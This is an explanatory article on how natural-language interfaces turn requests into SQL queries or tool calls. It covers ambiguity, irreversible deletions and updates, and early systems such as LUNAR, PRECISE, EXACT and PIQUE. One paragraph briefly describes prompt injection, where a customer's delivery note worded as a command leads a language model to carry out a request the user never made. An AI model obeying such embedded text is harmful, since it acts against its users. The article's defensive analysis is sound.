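# Safety Problems of Natural-Language Interfaces to Databases and Applications

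## How a plain-language request becomes a command

A natural-language interface is software that turns a request in ordinary language into a formal command for a database or an application and runs it. A shop manager can type "which customers still owe us money?" and get back a list of names, without knowing how the shop organises its records or which commands the database accepts. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) dates the first prototypes to the late 1960s and early 1970s. The appeal is much the same today, because many people need answers from data but few can write the commands. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) cites industry figures in which about two in three workers have access to business-intelligence tools, but only 21% feel confident that they can use data well.

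The same convenience causes the safety problems. Someone who could not have written the command usually cannot check it either, and may never see it. A wrong command can produce a plausible but false figure, show an employee records they have no right to see, or delete the wrong data. It can also carry out an outsider's instructions if the software processed text containing them.

### Tables, keys and joins

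Most business data sits in relational databases, which hold everything in tables. PostgreSQL is a widely used free database system, and its documentation page on the basics, PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and every column holds one type of data. An invented shop might keep a table called orders:

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount | status |
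|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 7 | 2 November | 40 | unpaid |
| 102 | 9 | 10 November | 25 | unpaid |
| 103 | 7 | 19 November | 60 | paid |
| 104 | 8 | 28 November | 15 | unpaid |
| 105 | 9 | 3 December | 80 | unpaid |

and another called customers:

| customer_id | name |
|---|---|
| 7 | Okafor |
| 8 | Lindqvist |
| 9 | Marsh |

The order_id column is the primary key of the orders table. Its values are never empty and never repeat, so each one identifies a single order. The table's customer_id column is a foreign key. Under the rules in PostgreSQL's *Constraints*, every value in it must match a row in the customers table, so the database rejects an order for a customer who is not listed there.

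The schema describes the tables, their columns and the links between them. It need not include the data they hold. For example, a schema can show that the orders table has a text column named status without showing whether the shop marks an unpaid order as "unpaid", "open" or "UNPAID". Software that fills in the wrong word may find no matches and report that nobody owes anything.

SQL is the standard formal language for reading and changing data held in tables. In SQL the manager's question becomes:

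```sql
SELECT customers.name, orders.amount
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE orders.status = 'unpaid';
```

The WHERE line keeps only the unpaid orders. The orders table contains no names, so the JOIN line pairs each order with the customer row that has the same customer_id. The result is four rows: Okafor 40, Marsh 25, Lindqvist 15, Marsh 80.

A query can produce a list that the database doesn't store. Androutsopoulos and colleagues give an example in which a query lists every employee's manager although no table pairs employees with managers. The query joins a table that gives each employee's department with another that gives each department's manager. A user who sees the result may well assume that the database contains such a list. That mistake is harmless while users only ask questions, but much less so once they ask for changes.

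A command that changes data looks much the same:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE order_id = 104;
```

This would remove Lindqvist's order. Only the WHERE line protects the other rows. According to PostgreSQL's *DELETE*, the same command without that line deletes every row and leaves "a valid, but empty table". The database raises no error, because a user may legitimately want to empty a table.

The other two everyday operations are INSERT, which adds rows, and UPDATE, which changes values in existing rows. A request that only retrieves data is a read request, and one that adds, changes or deletes data is a write request. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) notes that earlier tests of text-to-SQL (translating a natural-language request into an SQL query) dealt mostly with SELECT, so they provide evidence mainly about read requests.

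A single deletion can also remove rows from tables that don't appear in the command. Suppose the shop lists the articles in each order in another table, order_items. PostgreSQL lets the database designer decide what happens to those items when somebody deletes the order. By default, the database raises an error if any items still refer to the order. The designer can instead choose to "cascade" the deletion, which removes the items along with the order. That is sensible for order items, which are meaningless without their order, but someone reading only the DELETE command couldn't tell that the items would be deleted too.

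### Applications, language models and agents

Email programs, calendars and payment systems seldom accept SQL from outside. They offer a fixed set of operations, each with a name and some blanks to fill in. A tool call is a structured command, with a name and arguments, by which a language model operates another program. A call that reminds Lindqvist to pay could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_reminder",
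  "arguments": { "order_id": 104, "channel": "email" }
}
```

The tool's name specifies the action, like the verb in an SQL statement, and the order number specifies which record to act on, like the WHERE clause. A call with the right tool but the wrong order number sends a demand for payment to the wrong customer.

Tools can read or write data, as SQL commands can, but it is harder to tell from the outside which a tool does, because developers can give it any name. Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for tool calls, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. The standard cautiously treats a tool without labels as destructive and not read-only. Labels are only hints, however, so a tool marked read-only may still change data.

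A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. If the text so far consists of a schema and a request, a good continuation is an SQL query or a tool call. Dave and colleagues trace the path to this method from handwritten rules and templates through neural networks built specially for the task. They state the task as a formula:

Q̂ = arg max over Q of Pr(Q | q, S)

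Here q is the user's question, S is the schema and Q is any possible query. The system should produce the query Q̂ that is most probable given the question and the schema. The formula always yields a query, even when two readings of the question are almost equally probable. It also has no term for who is asking, what that person may do, or whether the text really came from that person. Safety checks for all of these problems must therefore happen outside the formula.

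An agent is a language model that issues tool calls in a loop, using each result to choose the next step. Given the request "chase up the unpaid orders", an agent might query the orders table, look up an address, send an email and then mark the order as reminded. Nobody reviews the intermediate steps unless the system is built to pause for review.

### From request to reply

Whatever the technology, the system interprets the request, produces a command, executes it and returns a reply. In the design that Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe as typical of their time, separate programs handled different stages. A parser and an interpreter turned the sentence into a logical statement of its meaning, which did not depend on how the database arranged its tables. Another program translated that statement into a database query, and a response generator worded the result. A language model often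 translates the sentence directly into SQL, so there may be no separate statement of the meaning to inspect.

A system can misinterpret a request even when every word is familiar. Dave and colleagues note that "name" in a film database may refer to the actor's name or the director's. The system also has to turn "last year" into a definite range of dates, which the request does not supply.

The command can be wrong even when the system has interpreted the request correctly. The software may join two tables on the wrong column or leave out a condition. The standard pipeline that Dave and colleagues set out includes a step that validates the query and repairs it if validation fails. This check is useful, but it tests whether the SQL works, so a query that adds up the wrong orders can still pass.

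The next step is a permission check. PostgreSQL carries out a DELETE only if the account connected to the database has the DELETE privilege on the table. That account may belong to the interface rather than to the person typing. If everyone's requests go through one powerful account, a clerk can use the interface to delete records that they could not delete directly. Dave and colleagues recommend read-only roles for agents, and access rules that limit each user to the data they are allowed to see.

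The instruction may also come from the wrong source. A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved data as the same kind of text, and a customer's delivery note can contain a sentence worded as a command. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. The system can therefore interpret an instruction correctly, write valid SQL and have the proper permissions, yet carry out a request the user never made.

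The last step is reporting the result to the user. After a successful deletion, PostgreSQL returns the word DELETE and the number of rows deleted. It returns the rows themselves only if the command includes a RETURNING clause. In SQLite, a small database engine found in phones and browsers, even the count can be too low, because it leaves out rows deleted through a cascade. If a language model then words the reply, that adds another translation, from the result back into ordinary language, which can introduce new errors.

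### One request with two readings

In this hypothetical example, a user of the shop's interface types "delete last month's unpaid orders" on 6 December. All five orders from the table above still exist, so the unpaid orders are those from 2, 10 and 28 November and 3 December.

If "last month" means the calendar month of November, the condition on the date is:

```sql
order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND order_date < '2026-12-01'
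```

If it means the past 30 days, the condition is:

```sql
order_date >= '2026-11-06' AND order_date <= '2026-12-06'
```

Both commands are valid SQL, and the same account could run either. Their effects differ:

| Unpaid order from | Calendar month of November | Past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | deleted | kept |
| 10 November | deleted | deleted |
| 28 November | deleted | deleted |
| 3 December | kept | deleted |

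Both commands delete three rows, so the message "3 rows deleted" doesn't show whether the software deleted the November orders or those of the past 30 days. A user who meant November would have no reason to suspect a mistake, even after counting the November orders beforehand. A list of the deleted dates would have shown which orders were deleted. The total value might also have shown this, since the November orders come to 80 and the orders of the past 30 days to 120, but only to a user who already knew what the total should be.

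Androutsopoulos and colleagues had this kind of misreading in mind when they warned that users may find it hard to tell that a system has answered a different question. Most English speakers would probably take "last month" on 6 December to mean November, but software makers still have to provide for both readings. Microsoft's *Create a relative date slicer and filter in Power BI*, a guide to a business reporting program, describes "Months" and "Months (Calendar)" as separate settings. On 20 July, the last two "Months" run from 21 May to 20 July, and the last two "Months (Calendar)" run from 1 May to 30 June. The guide recommends the calendar setting for comparisons between months because it leaves out partial months.

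Researchers who build text-to-SQL systems face the same difficulty. *Distill-C* (2025) includes rules for a language model that writes SQL. Under these rules, "last month" means the previous calendar month, while "in the last X months" means a period counted back from today, so a small change in wording changes the dates. *EHRSQL* (2023), a collection of questions about hospital records, warns that "one year ago" and "the last year" can differ depending on the context. A fixed rule like the one in *Distill-C* makes the software consistent, but it helps users only if they know the rule or happen to interpret the phrase the same way.

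### Wrong reads and wrong writes

If the user had only asked to see last month's unpaid orders, and the software had used the 30-day reading, the order from 3 December would have appeared on screen with its date. The user could then have reworded the request without harm, because a read does not change the database.

Read requests can cause harm even though they change nothing in the tables. A wrong total may go into a budget, or a manager may refuse a customer credit because of a debt that belongs to someone else. The shop can correct the figure later, but it cannot always reverse the decision. Disclosure is worse in this respect because it cannot be undone once someone has read a colleague's salary or a patient's diagnosis.

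A wrong write changes the data that later answers depend on. After the 30-day deletion, a request for December's unpaid orders returns an empty list. The list matches the database, but Marsh's order for 80 is now missing from both. Okafor's order from 2 November, which the shop meant to delete, is still there, so Okafor may keep getting reminders about it.

Whether the shop can undo the deletion depends largely on when somebody notices it. Databases can group commands into a transaction, which PostgreSQL's *Transactions* describes as a single operation that happens completely or not at all. The user or the software can abandon the transaction until it is committed. The documentation for Appwrite, a platform for building applications, gives the example of a command that deletes every row of an accounts table. The table appears empty inside the transaction, but a ROLLBACK command restores the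 rows. Once the software commits the transaction, it can no longer be rolled back. If the interface commits before it replies, the user reads "3 rows deleted" too late to roll back. The shop can then recover the rows only from a backup, if it has one, and last night's backup will not contain this morning's orders.

Tool calls often cannot be rolled back the way a database transaction can. An email cannot be recalled once it has reached a customer, and a payment to the wrong account may be recoverable only if the recipient cooperates. If an agent deletes an order and then emails the customer about it, a database rollback can restore the order but cannot retract the email.

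## Hand-built interfaces and their known limits, 1970 to 2004

LUNAR, the best-known natural-language interface of the early 1970s, answered geologists' questions about chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon samples. Its database recorded aluminium as AL2O3 and high-alkali rocks as TYPEAS. Without LUNAR, a geologist who wanted the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks would have needed to know those codes, the name of the right file and the names of its fields, as Woods explained in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (1978).

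### Grammars and dictionaries

LUNAR's builders wrote its knowledge of English by hand, as a grammar and a dictionary of about 3,500 words. A parser used these to work out the structure of a sentence. Handwritten rules then looked for patterns in that structure, and each rule that found its pattern supplied a piece of formal notation. The pieces formed a small program, which LUNAR ran against a table of 13,000 chemical analyses. For a request to list the samples that contain silicon, the program looked like this:

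```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) :
  (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))
```

The query goes through the samples one at a time, keeps those that contain silicon and prints their names. For a request about "some" samples or "more than three" samples, only EVERY changes. LUNAR treated "the" in the same way, as a claim that exactly one object fits the description, and reported a problem if that claim was false.

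Geologists tried a preliminary version of LUNAR in 1971, typing their questions without any instructions on phrasing. It answered 78% correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10% because of serious parsing or interpretation problems. Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI* gives the total as 111 questions, or about 87 correct answers and 11 serious failures.

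That was a good result for 1971, but the test conditions were favorable. Woods counted only questions that the database could answer, and left out comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle. Vice adds that LUNAR had much more difficulty with questions from people who were not geologists. The percentages also combine failures that gave the user an error with those that gave a wrong answer, which do far more harm. LUNAR never went into full operational use, so nobody learned how well it would work for a wider public.

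LADDER, from the late 1970s, used a "semantic grammar", which has knowledge of the subject built into it. In an example about moon rocks, Androutsopoulos and colleagues show that a grammar based only on categories such as noun and verb accepts "which rock contains light" as readily as "which rock contains magnesium". A semantic grammar has categories such as Substance and Radiation and allows only a substance after "contains", so it rejects the nonsensical question before it becomes a query. But a grammar written for rocks is useless for a database of employees, so LADDER needed a new one for every application. In *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) estimate that such systems typically took months of a programmer's time per database.

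TEAM, from the mid-1980s, was an attempt to hand this work to the customer's database administrator, who would know the tables but no linguistics. It asked the administrator questions about each table and then about each column. For a table of computer chips, it asked what the rows described (processors), what else people called them (chips), which column was the key, and whether one could ask "who" they were (no). SRI, a research institute in California, described the same approach in *Transportable Natural-Language Interfaces To Databases*. This made interfaces easier to move to new databases, but a user's question could fail because the administrator had forgotten to mention something during setup.

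Some designers matched patterns of words instead of using a grammar. Their systems could look impressive and then fail badly. Androutsopoulos and colleagues mention one that was asked for the titles of employees in Los Angeles and reported the state where each employee worked, because it interpreted "in" as the postal code for Indiana. That answer was visibly wrong because it gave states instead of job titles. If the request had been for a total, the same misreading might have produced a plausible number.

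### Restated queries and loaded questions

Even a good grammar often allows two readings of a sentence. In "employees in the company with a driving licence", the licence could grammatically belong to the company. MASQUE, a system from Edinburgh, could rule this out with a "world model", which combined a hierarchy of the kinds of thing in the database with rules about how they could be related, such as that only a person can hold a driving licence. Such rules don't help with "employees in the division making shoes", because either the division or the employees may make the shoes. A system can then ask the user to choose a reading, or it can answer both and label them, as the commercial system Parlance did. Asked for the average salary of two groups joined by "and", Parlance printed an average for each group and another for both together.

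These methods work only if the software notices the ambiguity. RENDEZVOUS, designed in the 1970s by Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model on which SQL databases rest, did not depend on this. It restated every query in English, and the user confirmed or corrected it before the search began. TQA, an IBM system, translated the finished SQL query back into English, so a mistake made at any earlier stage might show up in the translation. ASK, another system of the period, showed users how it had interpreted their pronouns. If a user asked about a ship and then typed "What is it?", ASK repeated the question with "the ship whose destination is unknown" in place of "it".

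The restatement has to be more precise than the request. If the shop manager who typed "delete last month's unpaid orders" had seen "unpaid orders from 6 November to 6 December", the 30-day reading would have been obvious. Repeating "last month's unpaid orders" would have hidden it. The user also has to read the restatement carefully, which later studies of people checking queries suggest is demanding.

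A correct translation can still mislead if the question rests on a false assumption. Suppose the manager asks which customers in Leeds returned their November orders, and the answer is "none". The manager will probably conclude that the Leeds customers are satisfied, but the SQL query would also return nothing if the shop had no customers in Leeds. Jerrold Kaplan worked on such loaded questions in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Kaplan's remedy was to check the parts of the question when the whole returned nothing. In this example, the system would check whether there are any customers in Leeds and whether any of them ordered in November, then tell the user which assumption was false.

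Sometimes the strictly logical answer is even worse than "none". Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe a case in which Loqui, a commercial system, was asked whether every person who works on 20 projects works on one called Hoscom. Nobody worked on 20 projects, so the logical answer was yes, but Loqui instead replied that there was no such person. A related mistake occurs when a company's database holds salaries only for employees and a user asks for the salary of each client. A search would return nothing, but MASQUE could use its world model to detect beforehand that no client is an employee and report the mismatch.

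Helpful replies are hard to automate. If a user asks for an American Airlines night flight to Dallas and there is none, the system can drop one condition and search again. Dropping the airline may turn up a useful United flight, but the system could also drop the destination and offer a flight to Miami. To choose well, it needs a rule that the destination is probably the traveller's goal and the airline only a preference. Somebody has to write such rules for every subject the database covers.

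### Limits that users could not see

Hand-built systems understood only part of English, and users had no way of telling which part. SQL, by contrast, has a manual, and the database will run any query that follows the rules in it. MASQUE could handle a question about the countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but not one about the countries "bordering the Baltic and Sweden", although someone who succeeded with the first would expect the second to work. According to Androutsopoulos and colleagues, users also commonly made the opposite mistake of giving up, after one failure, on questions that the system could have answered.

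Word order alone could cause a failure. *Studies in the Evaluation of a Domain-Independent Natural Language Query System* (Jarke, Krause and Vassiliou, 1984) reviewed trials of one system in German and English. In a German trial, a phrase meaning "students who are not promoted in class 5" failed because the user put the class after the verb, and the system accepted the phrase only with the verb at the very end. Users coped fairly well with missing synonyms, because they could guess that a word was unknown and try another. They often found no way around word-order failures and did not learn to avoid them.

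A rejected question also left users unsure whether the grammar couldn't handle their phrasing or the database contained nothing on the subject. If they guessed wrong, they could keep rewording a question about salaries when the database had no salaries, or abandon a question that would have worked with different wording. Some systems displayed messages such as "unknown word" or "syntax too complex" to help users identify the problem.

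The longest-lasting problem was that users assumed a system that could process English was intelligent. They expected it to have common sense and to infer facts that the database did not state. A hospital database may hold every patient's age, diagnoses and treatments without recording who is likely to develop lung disease. To answer that question, a system needs medical rules. Androutsopoulos and colleagues sketch some as an illustration, in which "likely" means a probability above 0.7 and a smoker's probability is 0.7. A patient whose only risk factor is smoking is therefore left off the list, and a doctor reading it would not know that this depended on where someone had set the threshold.

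### Trials against SQL

A direct comparison did not show the clear advantage for natural language that would be expected if formal languages were much harder to learn. In this experiment, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues review, 55 people, from novices to programmers, used SQL, a graphical interface and a natural-language interface after some training in each. They did about equally well with all three on most queries, though natural language seemed to have an edge where a query combined many tables or differed from the training examples. Another study, of a commercial product called Intellect, favoured natural language for casual users who already knew the database well and kept to a narrow subject.

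*A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) reported much less encouraging results from a study at New York University. Eight people hired for the study answered real requests from the business school about its alumni and their donations. Half began with SQL and half with a prototype natural-language system, and they swapped after about six weeks.

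| | SQL | Natural language |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks essentially solved | 44.2% | 17.1% |
| Queries with essentially correct output | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Average length of a query, in words and symbols | 34 | 11 |
| Average number of queries per task | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Average time per query | 10.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

Natural-language queries were shorter and quicker to write, but most of them failed, partly because of bugs in the prototype. The researchers did not fix several of these bugs until the first phase was nearly over, and the success rate for natural language then rose from 4.8% to 30.0%. One person accounted for more than half of the natural-language successes. The study had only eight users and one immature system, so it cannot show which approach is better in general.

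The main problem with SQL was user error, including typing and syntax mistakes, while the main problem with natural language was missing features in the system or the application. When asked why a session had failed, natural-language users said they "couldn't figure out how to do it" in 52% of sessions, compared with 20% for SQL. After a failed query, natural-language users were nearly twice as likely to rephrase, while SQL users more often tried the same query again. Rephrasing is what one would expect from people who cannot tell whether the wording or the database is at fault.

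The field study also cast doubt on laboratory tests. An earlier pencil-and-paper test had found no significant difference between the two groups, and both did far worse in the field than the researchers had expected from laboratory results. They blamed the complexity of real work and generous marking in the laboratory. When they marked the field queries by the laboratory's standard, the scores became similar.

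In German trials of the same system, the error rate depended heavily on the application. Teachers at a school in Mannheim asked 7,278 questions about pupils' grades, 6,603 of them from a single teacher, and the error rate was 7%. When the developers moved that version to computer maintenance records at IBM, the error rate was about 53%, even though the user had worked with the database for five years. Errors in these trials were breakdowns in the exchange between user and machine, so wrong answers that nobody noticed may not have been counted.

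The trials also weakened the main argument for natural language. In the 1984 review, Jarke and colleagues report that students needed at most 6 hours and 40 minutes to learn a formal query language well enough to translate a typical session of the teachers' questions with 5% to 11% errors. Six secretaries managed reasonably after 11 hours. They acknowledge that the tests did not measure how much people forget, and that a formal language can be a psychological burden. For someone who queries a database twice a year, forgetting may matter more than the initial learning time.

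Commercial expectations had far exceeded these results. In 1985 the research firm Ovum predicted that natural language would be a standard option in database software by 1987. In 1995, Androutsopoulos and colleagues still described such interfaces as exotic.

### Menus and forms

One way to remove the hidden limits was to show users the permitted sentences. In NLMENU, a system from the 1980s, users built each request by choosing words from lists. Someone looking for red parts would choose "Find", then "color", "and", "name", "of" and "parts", then "whose color is", and finally one of the available colours. After every choice, NLMENU used its grammar to display only the words that could come next. Users could not misspell a word or compose a sentence that the system would reject. They could also browse the menus to find out what the database covered.

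Customising NLMENU for a new application took between one and 30 hours, a fraction of the time an open grammar required, because the menus allowed so few sentences. But long questions meant a tedious search through the lists. The menus ensured that the system could parse a request, but users could still pick the wrong one, and the opening screen listed "Delete" and "Insert" beside "Find".

Shoptalk, a system for managing factories, combined a form with free text. The user chose an action, such as moving a batch of goods, and filled in separate fields for what to move and where, by typing or by pointing at a diagram. Separate fields remove some ambiguities that a parser cannot resolve. In "put the block in the box on the table in the corner", it is unclear where the description of the block ends and the destination begins. Entering "the block in the box" in one field and "on the table in the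 corner" in another makes this clear. Users could still type English phrases such as "each baked lot", which would take many clicks to specify by pointing.

### Dijkstra's objection

Menus and forms use English but restrict what users can express. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, an essay from the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that the freedom of natural language was the problem. He was writing about programming in general, but his argument applies to database requests with little change.

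Computers do exactly what their instructions tell them, even when those instructions contain an obvious mistake. Early machine code had almost no redundancy, so nearly any slip produced another valid instruction. Programming languages improved on this because many silly mistakes now broke a rule and resulted in an error message "instead of in an erroneous answer". Dijkstra thought the great merit of formal notation was that a few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. Removing the rules makes a computer more pleasant to use, but it also removes this protection. Dijkstra warned that people who praise a language for its ease of use may really be praising "the ease of making undetected mistakes".

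The user might not have less to do, either. Dijkstra pointed out that communicating across an interface is itself work, so a badly chosen interface can increase the load on both person and machine. The New York users, who wrote shorter queries but needed more of them, fit that description fairly well. Dijkstra also claimed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress resumed with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz. That claim is sweeping, and the argument about undetected mistakes does not depend on it.

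SQL offers only some of this protection, because many serious mistakes are valid statements. A misspelled column name raises an error, but a DELETE without its WHERE clause does not, and neither does a query for the wrong month. SQL is also not always the realistic alternative to a natural-language interface. At the New York business school, the official who handled questions about alumni did not write SQL but telephoned a representative elsewhere in the university, who periodically ran reports. She had to explain her question in English to another person, who could also misunderstand it.

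The best reply to Dijkstra is to accept the value of formal notation but put it inside the software. A database covers a small, well-defined part of the world, so its tables and columns limit what a question can sensibly mean. Users could still type English, but the software would translate a question only when its words fit the database under strict rules. Otherwise, it would return an error message instead of a wrong answer. For this to work, the rules must be strict enough to exclude misreadings and loose enough to let most real questions through.

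### PRECISE and semantic tractability

Popescu and colleagues built PRECISE at the University of Washington. They reasoned that users would forgive an interface for reporting that it could not interpret a question, but would stop trusting one that wrongly listed a restaurant as open on Sunday.

PRECISE first compiles a lexicon from the database. It takes the name of every table, column and value, reduces the words to their stems and adds synonyms from WordNet, a general dictionary of word meanings. A word or group of words that matches one of these database elements is a token. A parser then works out which tokens in the question are attached to each other, as "Unix" is to "system" in "a Unix system". In the simplified definition that the researchers give, a question is semantically tractable if it can be divided into tokens, ignoring words such as "the", so that all of these conditions hold:

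- Every remaining word belongs to exactly one token, no token occurs twice, and at least one is a question word such as "what" or "where".
- Each token matches a different database element.
- Each token that names a column is attached to a token for a value in that column.
- Each value whose column the question does not name can be assigned to a suitable column, and no column is used twice.
- Each token that names a table is attached to a token for a column or value in that table.

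Their example is "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", put to a table of jobs with columns for description, platform and company. "HP" could be a company or a type of computer. "System" is a synonym for the platform column, and "Unix" can only be a platform. Since each column may take only one value, HP must be the company, and "what" is left with the description. PRECISE finds this solution by treating the values as units of flow through a network in which each column can carry one unit. If HP is the company, all three values get through. If HP is the platform, Unix is blocked and only two do. The resulting query is:

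```sql
SELECT DISTINCT Description FROM JOB
WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix';
```

If the rules permit two readings that lead to different queries, PRECISE asks the user to choose. "Systems analyst jobs", for example, could mean jobs with that title or analyst jobs in the field of systems. If the rules permit no reading, PRECISE asks for a paraphrase.

Popescu and colleagues proved that, given a lexicon and a record of which words are attached to which, PRECISE is sound and complete for every semantically tractable question, meaning that it returns every mapping that satisfies the rules and no others. It also rejects every question that is not semantically tractable.

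This guarantee is real, but it covers whether the mapping follows the rules and does not directly cover what the user meant. It also assumes that the lexicon and the parser's output are correct. Suppose the shop's lexicon lists Marsh only as a customer, and somebody asks "What are the Marsh orders?", meaning orders from a village called Marsh. Every word is in the lexicon and exactly one mapping satisfies the rules, so PRECISE would confidently answer the wrong question. It does guard against unknown words by refusing any question that contains one.

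Whether the rules capture what people mean therefore has to be tested. The researchers used three databases, with several hundred English questions for each and SQL translations written by an expert. Tractable questions made up 97% of the restaurant set, 88% of the jobs set and 77.5% of the geography set. On those questions, all of PRECISE's queries matched the expert's. PRECISE also made no mistakes on 70 new questions per database from graduate students, while the accuracy of a rival system that had learned from examples fell by 5.6% on average. Microsoft's English Query did far worse than either, although an undergraduate had spent over 15 hours per database setting it up. It confused counties with cities and ignored parts of questions that it could not parse.

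PRECISE made no errors on several hundred questions, which is impressive and better than any other result in this section. However, the databases were small, the questions were fairly simple, and the trade-off was that PRECISE rejected more than a fifth of the geography questions. It could not answer a question about the neighbourhoods of Chicago because "neighborhood" was not in its lexicon. It was right to reject another question, about the population density of major cities, because the database had densities only for states.

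### From questions to commands

*A Reliable Natural Language Interface To Household Appliances* (Yates, Etzioni and Weld, 2003) extended PRECISE to requests for action. Its program, EXACT, operated a simulated Panasonic telephone with an answering machine. EXACT represented the phone's state as a small database and used PRECISE to translate each request into an SQL query or update. For an update, a planner then searched for a series of button presses that would produce the new state. If the translator and the planner are both sound and complete, so is the combination, provided that the model of the phone is accurate.

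The researchers collected 72 requests from seven people and set aside 11, such as "It's too loud", that only hinted at what the speaker wanted. EXACT interpreted 82% of the other 61, and every interpretation was correct. When it could offer the user a choice of two readings, the figure rose to 86.9%. "Turn up the volume" needed such a choice, because the phone had separate volume settings for the ringer and the answering machine.

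An interface could understand a request correctly and still carry it out harmfully. The phone that EXACT controlled had a single command that deleted all messages, so the shortest way to carry out "delete my old messages" would also have deleted the new ones. EXACT prevented this by including the rest of the phone's state in the goal, so the planner had to keep the new messages. Its plan was to play the messages one by one and delete only the old ones. Database researchers had worked on unwanted changes of this kind two decades earlier.

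Even this plan had a side effect. In the researchers' model of the phone, playing a message changes its status from new to old, and the goal they print for this request lists the surviving messages as old. Nothing is lost the first time, but if the user later repeated the request, EXACT would delete those messages as well.

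## Requests to change data and their side effects, 1981 to 1984

Most early interfaces could only read data. Even in 1995, Androutsopoulos and colleagues knew of few that accepted requests to change the database. Jerrold Kaplan, who had worked on loaded questions, and James Davidson studied such requests at Stanford and built a prototype called PIQUE. In *Natural Language Access to Data Bases* (1983), they trace the difficulty to the user's simplified picture of the database. The simplification is harmless for a question, because every correct way of running the query gives the same answer. But there may be several ways to make a change, and they can leave the database in different states.

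### Brown's new manager

Their main example is a company database with two tables:

| Employee | Salary | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30 | Inventory |
| White | 35 | Marketing |
| Brown | 25 | Sales |
| Smith | 25 | Sales |
| Pullum | 25 | Sales |

| Department | Manager |
|---|---|
| Sales | Jones |
| Marketing | Baker |
| Inventory | Fisher |

A user asks for the employees and their managers and gets a list showing Jones as the manager of Brown, Smith and Pullum. The user then types "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker", and the interface replies "Done". Next the user asks for the average salary of Jones's employees, and the answer is $0. Jones has no employees left, because the change also moved Smith and Pullum to Baker.

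The database stores only Brown's department and that department's manager, so the interface had to change one or the other. In SQL, the two options are:

```sql
-- (a) give the Sales department a new manager
UPDATE departments SET manager = 'Baker' WHERE department = 'Sales';

-- (b) move Brown to the Marketing department
UPDATE employees SET department = 'Marketing' WHERE employee = 'Brown';
```

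The interface in the example chose (a). As with the unpaid orders, a row count would not have helped, because each command changes exactly one row. The user discovered the mistake only because the next question happened to be about Jones's employees.

Davidson and Kaplan distinguish three kinds of troublesome request. A request is impossible if hidden constraints rule out every way of carrying it out, ambiguous if there are several ways, and pathological if every way has side effects that the user did not expect. The request about Brown is ambiguous. It is not pathological, because option (b) changes nothing else on the user's list.

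### The view and the database

The formal account starts from D, the current state of the database, and F, the function that produces the user's view of it. Here F joins the two tables on department and keeps only the employee and the manager. The requested change is u, so u(F(D)) is the list that the user expects to see afterwards. The interface cannot edit that list directly, so it has to find a translation T(u), which is a change to the tables, such that

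F(T(u)(D)) = u(F(D))

or as close to this as possible. In other words, changing the tables and then computing the list should give the same result as editing the list by hand. For Brown, the two translations work out like this:

| Employee | Before: F(D) | Requested: u(F(D)) | After (a) | After (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Fisher | Fisher | Fisher | Fisher |
| White | Baker | Baker | Baker | Baker |
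| Brown | Jones | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Smith | Jones | Jones | Baker | Jones |
| Pullum | Jones | Jones | Baker | Jones |

Option (b) satisfies the equation exactly, and option (a) fails to satisfy it in two rows. Running F backwards is difficult because each state of the database gives one list, but a given list may correspond to many states or to none. If every employee's row held the manager's name, there would be only one sensible place to make the change.

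### How PIQUE chose

PIQUE began by inferring the user's view from the conversation. To list employees with their managers, for example, it had to find a path through the tables that included departments. The view contained only what the user had mentioned along that path, so it left out departments. When a write request arrived, PIQUE compared it with the most recent view and then with earlier ones. If none fitted, it inferred a view from the request alone. This method tends to underestimate what users know, but Davidson and Kaplan accepted that, preferring a pedantic system to a mysterious one.

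It then generated candidate changes. An infinite number of changes would literally satisfy most requests, mainly by adding dummy records, so PIQUE considered only those that the wording suggested. Suppose a ship called Totor is in dock 12 in Naples, and no other ship is in Naples. In a question, "Totor", "the ship in dock 12" and "the ship in Naples" all pick out the same record. In a write request they differ:

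| Request | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Change Totor to Pequod | Rename the ship |
| Change the ship in dock 12 to Pequod | Rename the ship, or move a ship called Pequod into the dock |
| Change the ship in Naples to Pequod | Either of these, or assign to Naples a dock that already holds the Pequod |

Each phrase is in effect a procedure for finding a record, and the user wants it to find something else next time. PIQUE followed the procedure through the tables and could produce a candidate change from each link along the way and from the value at the end.

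The ranking of the candidates rests on an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. To judge what would happen if kangaroos had no tails, Lewis argued, one should imagine the world most like ours in which they have none, and not a world in which they also use crutches. Davidson and Kaplan treat a write request in the same way, as a request for the nearest state of the database in which it is true. From best to worst, PIQUE ranked candidates as follows:

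1. changes with no side effects on the user's current view;
2. changes with side effects on that view;
3. changes that go against a guideline in the schema, such as a label marking a dock's location as "static", meaning that it rarely changes;
4. changes that break a firm constraint, such as a rule that no two employees share a number.

PIQUE never carried out a change of the last kind. Guidelines only lowered a candidate's rank, so PIQUE would move a dock if that was the only way to satisfy a request.

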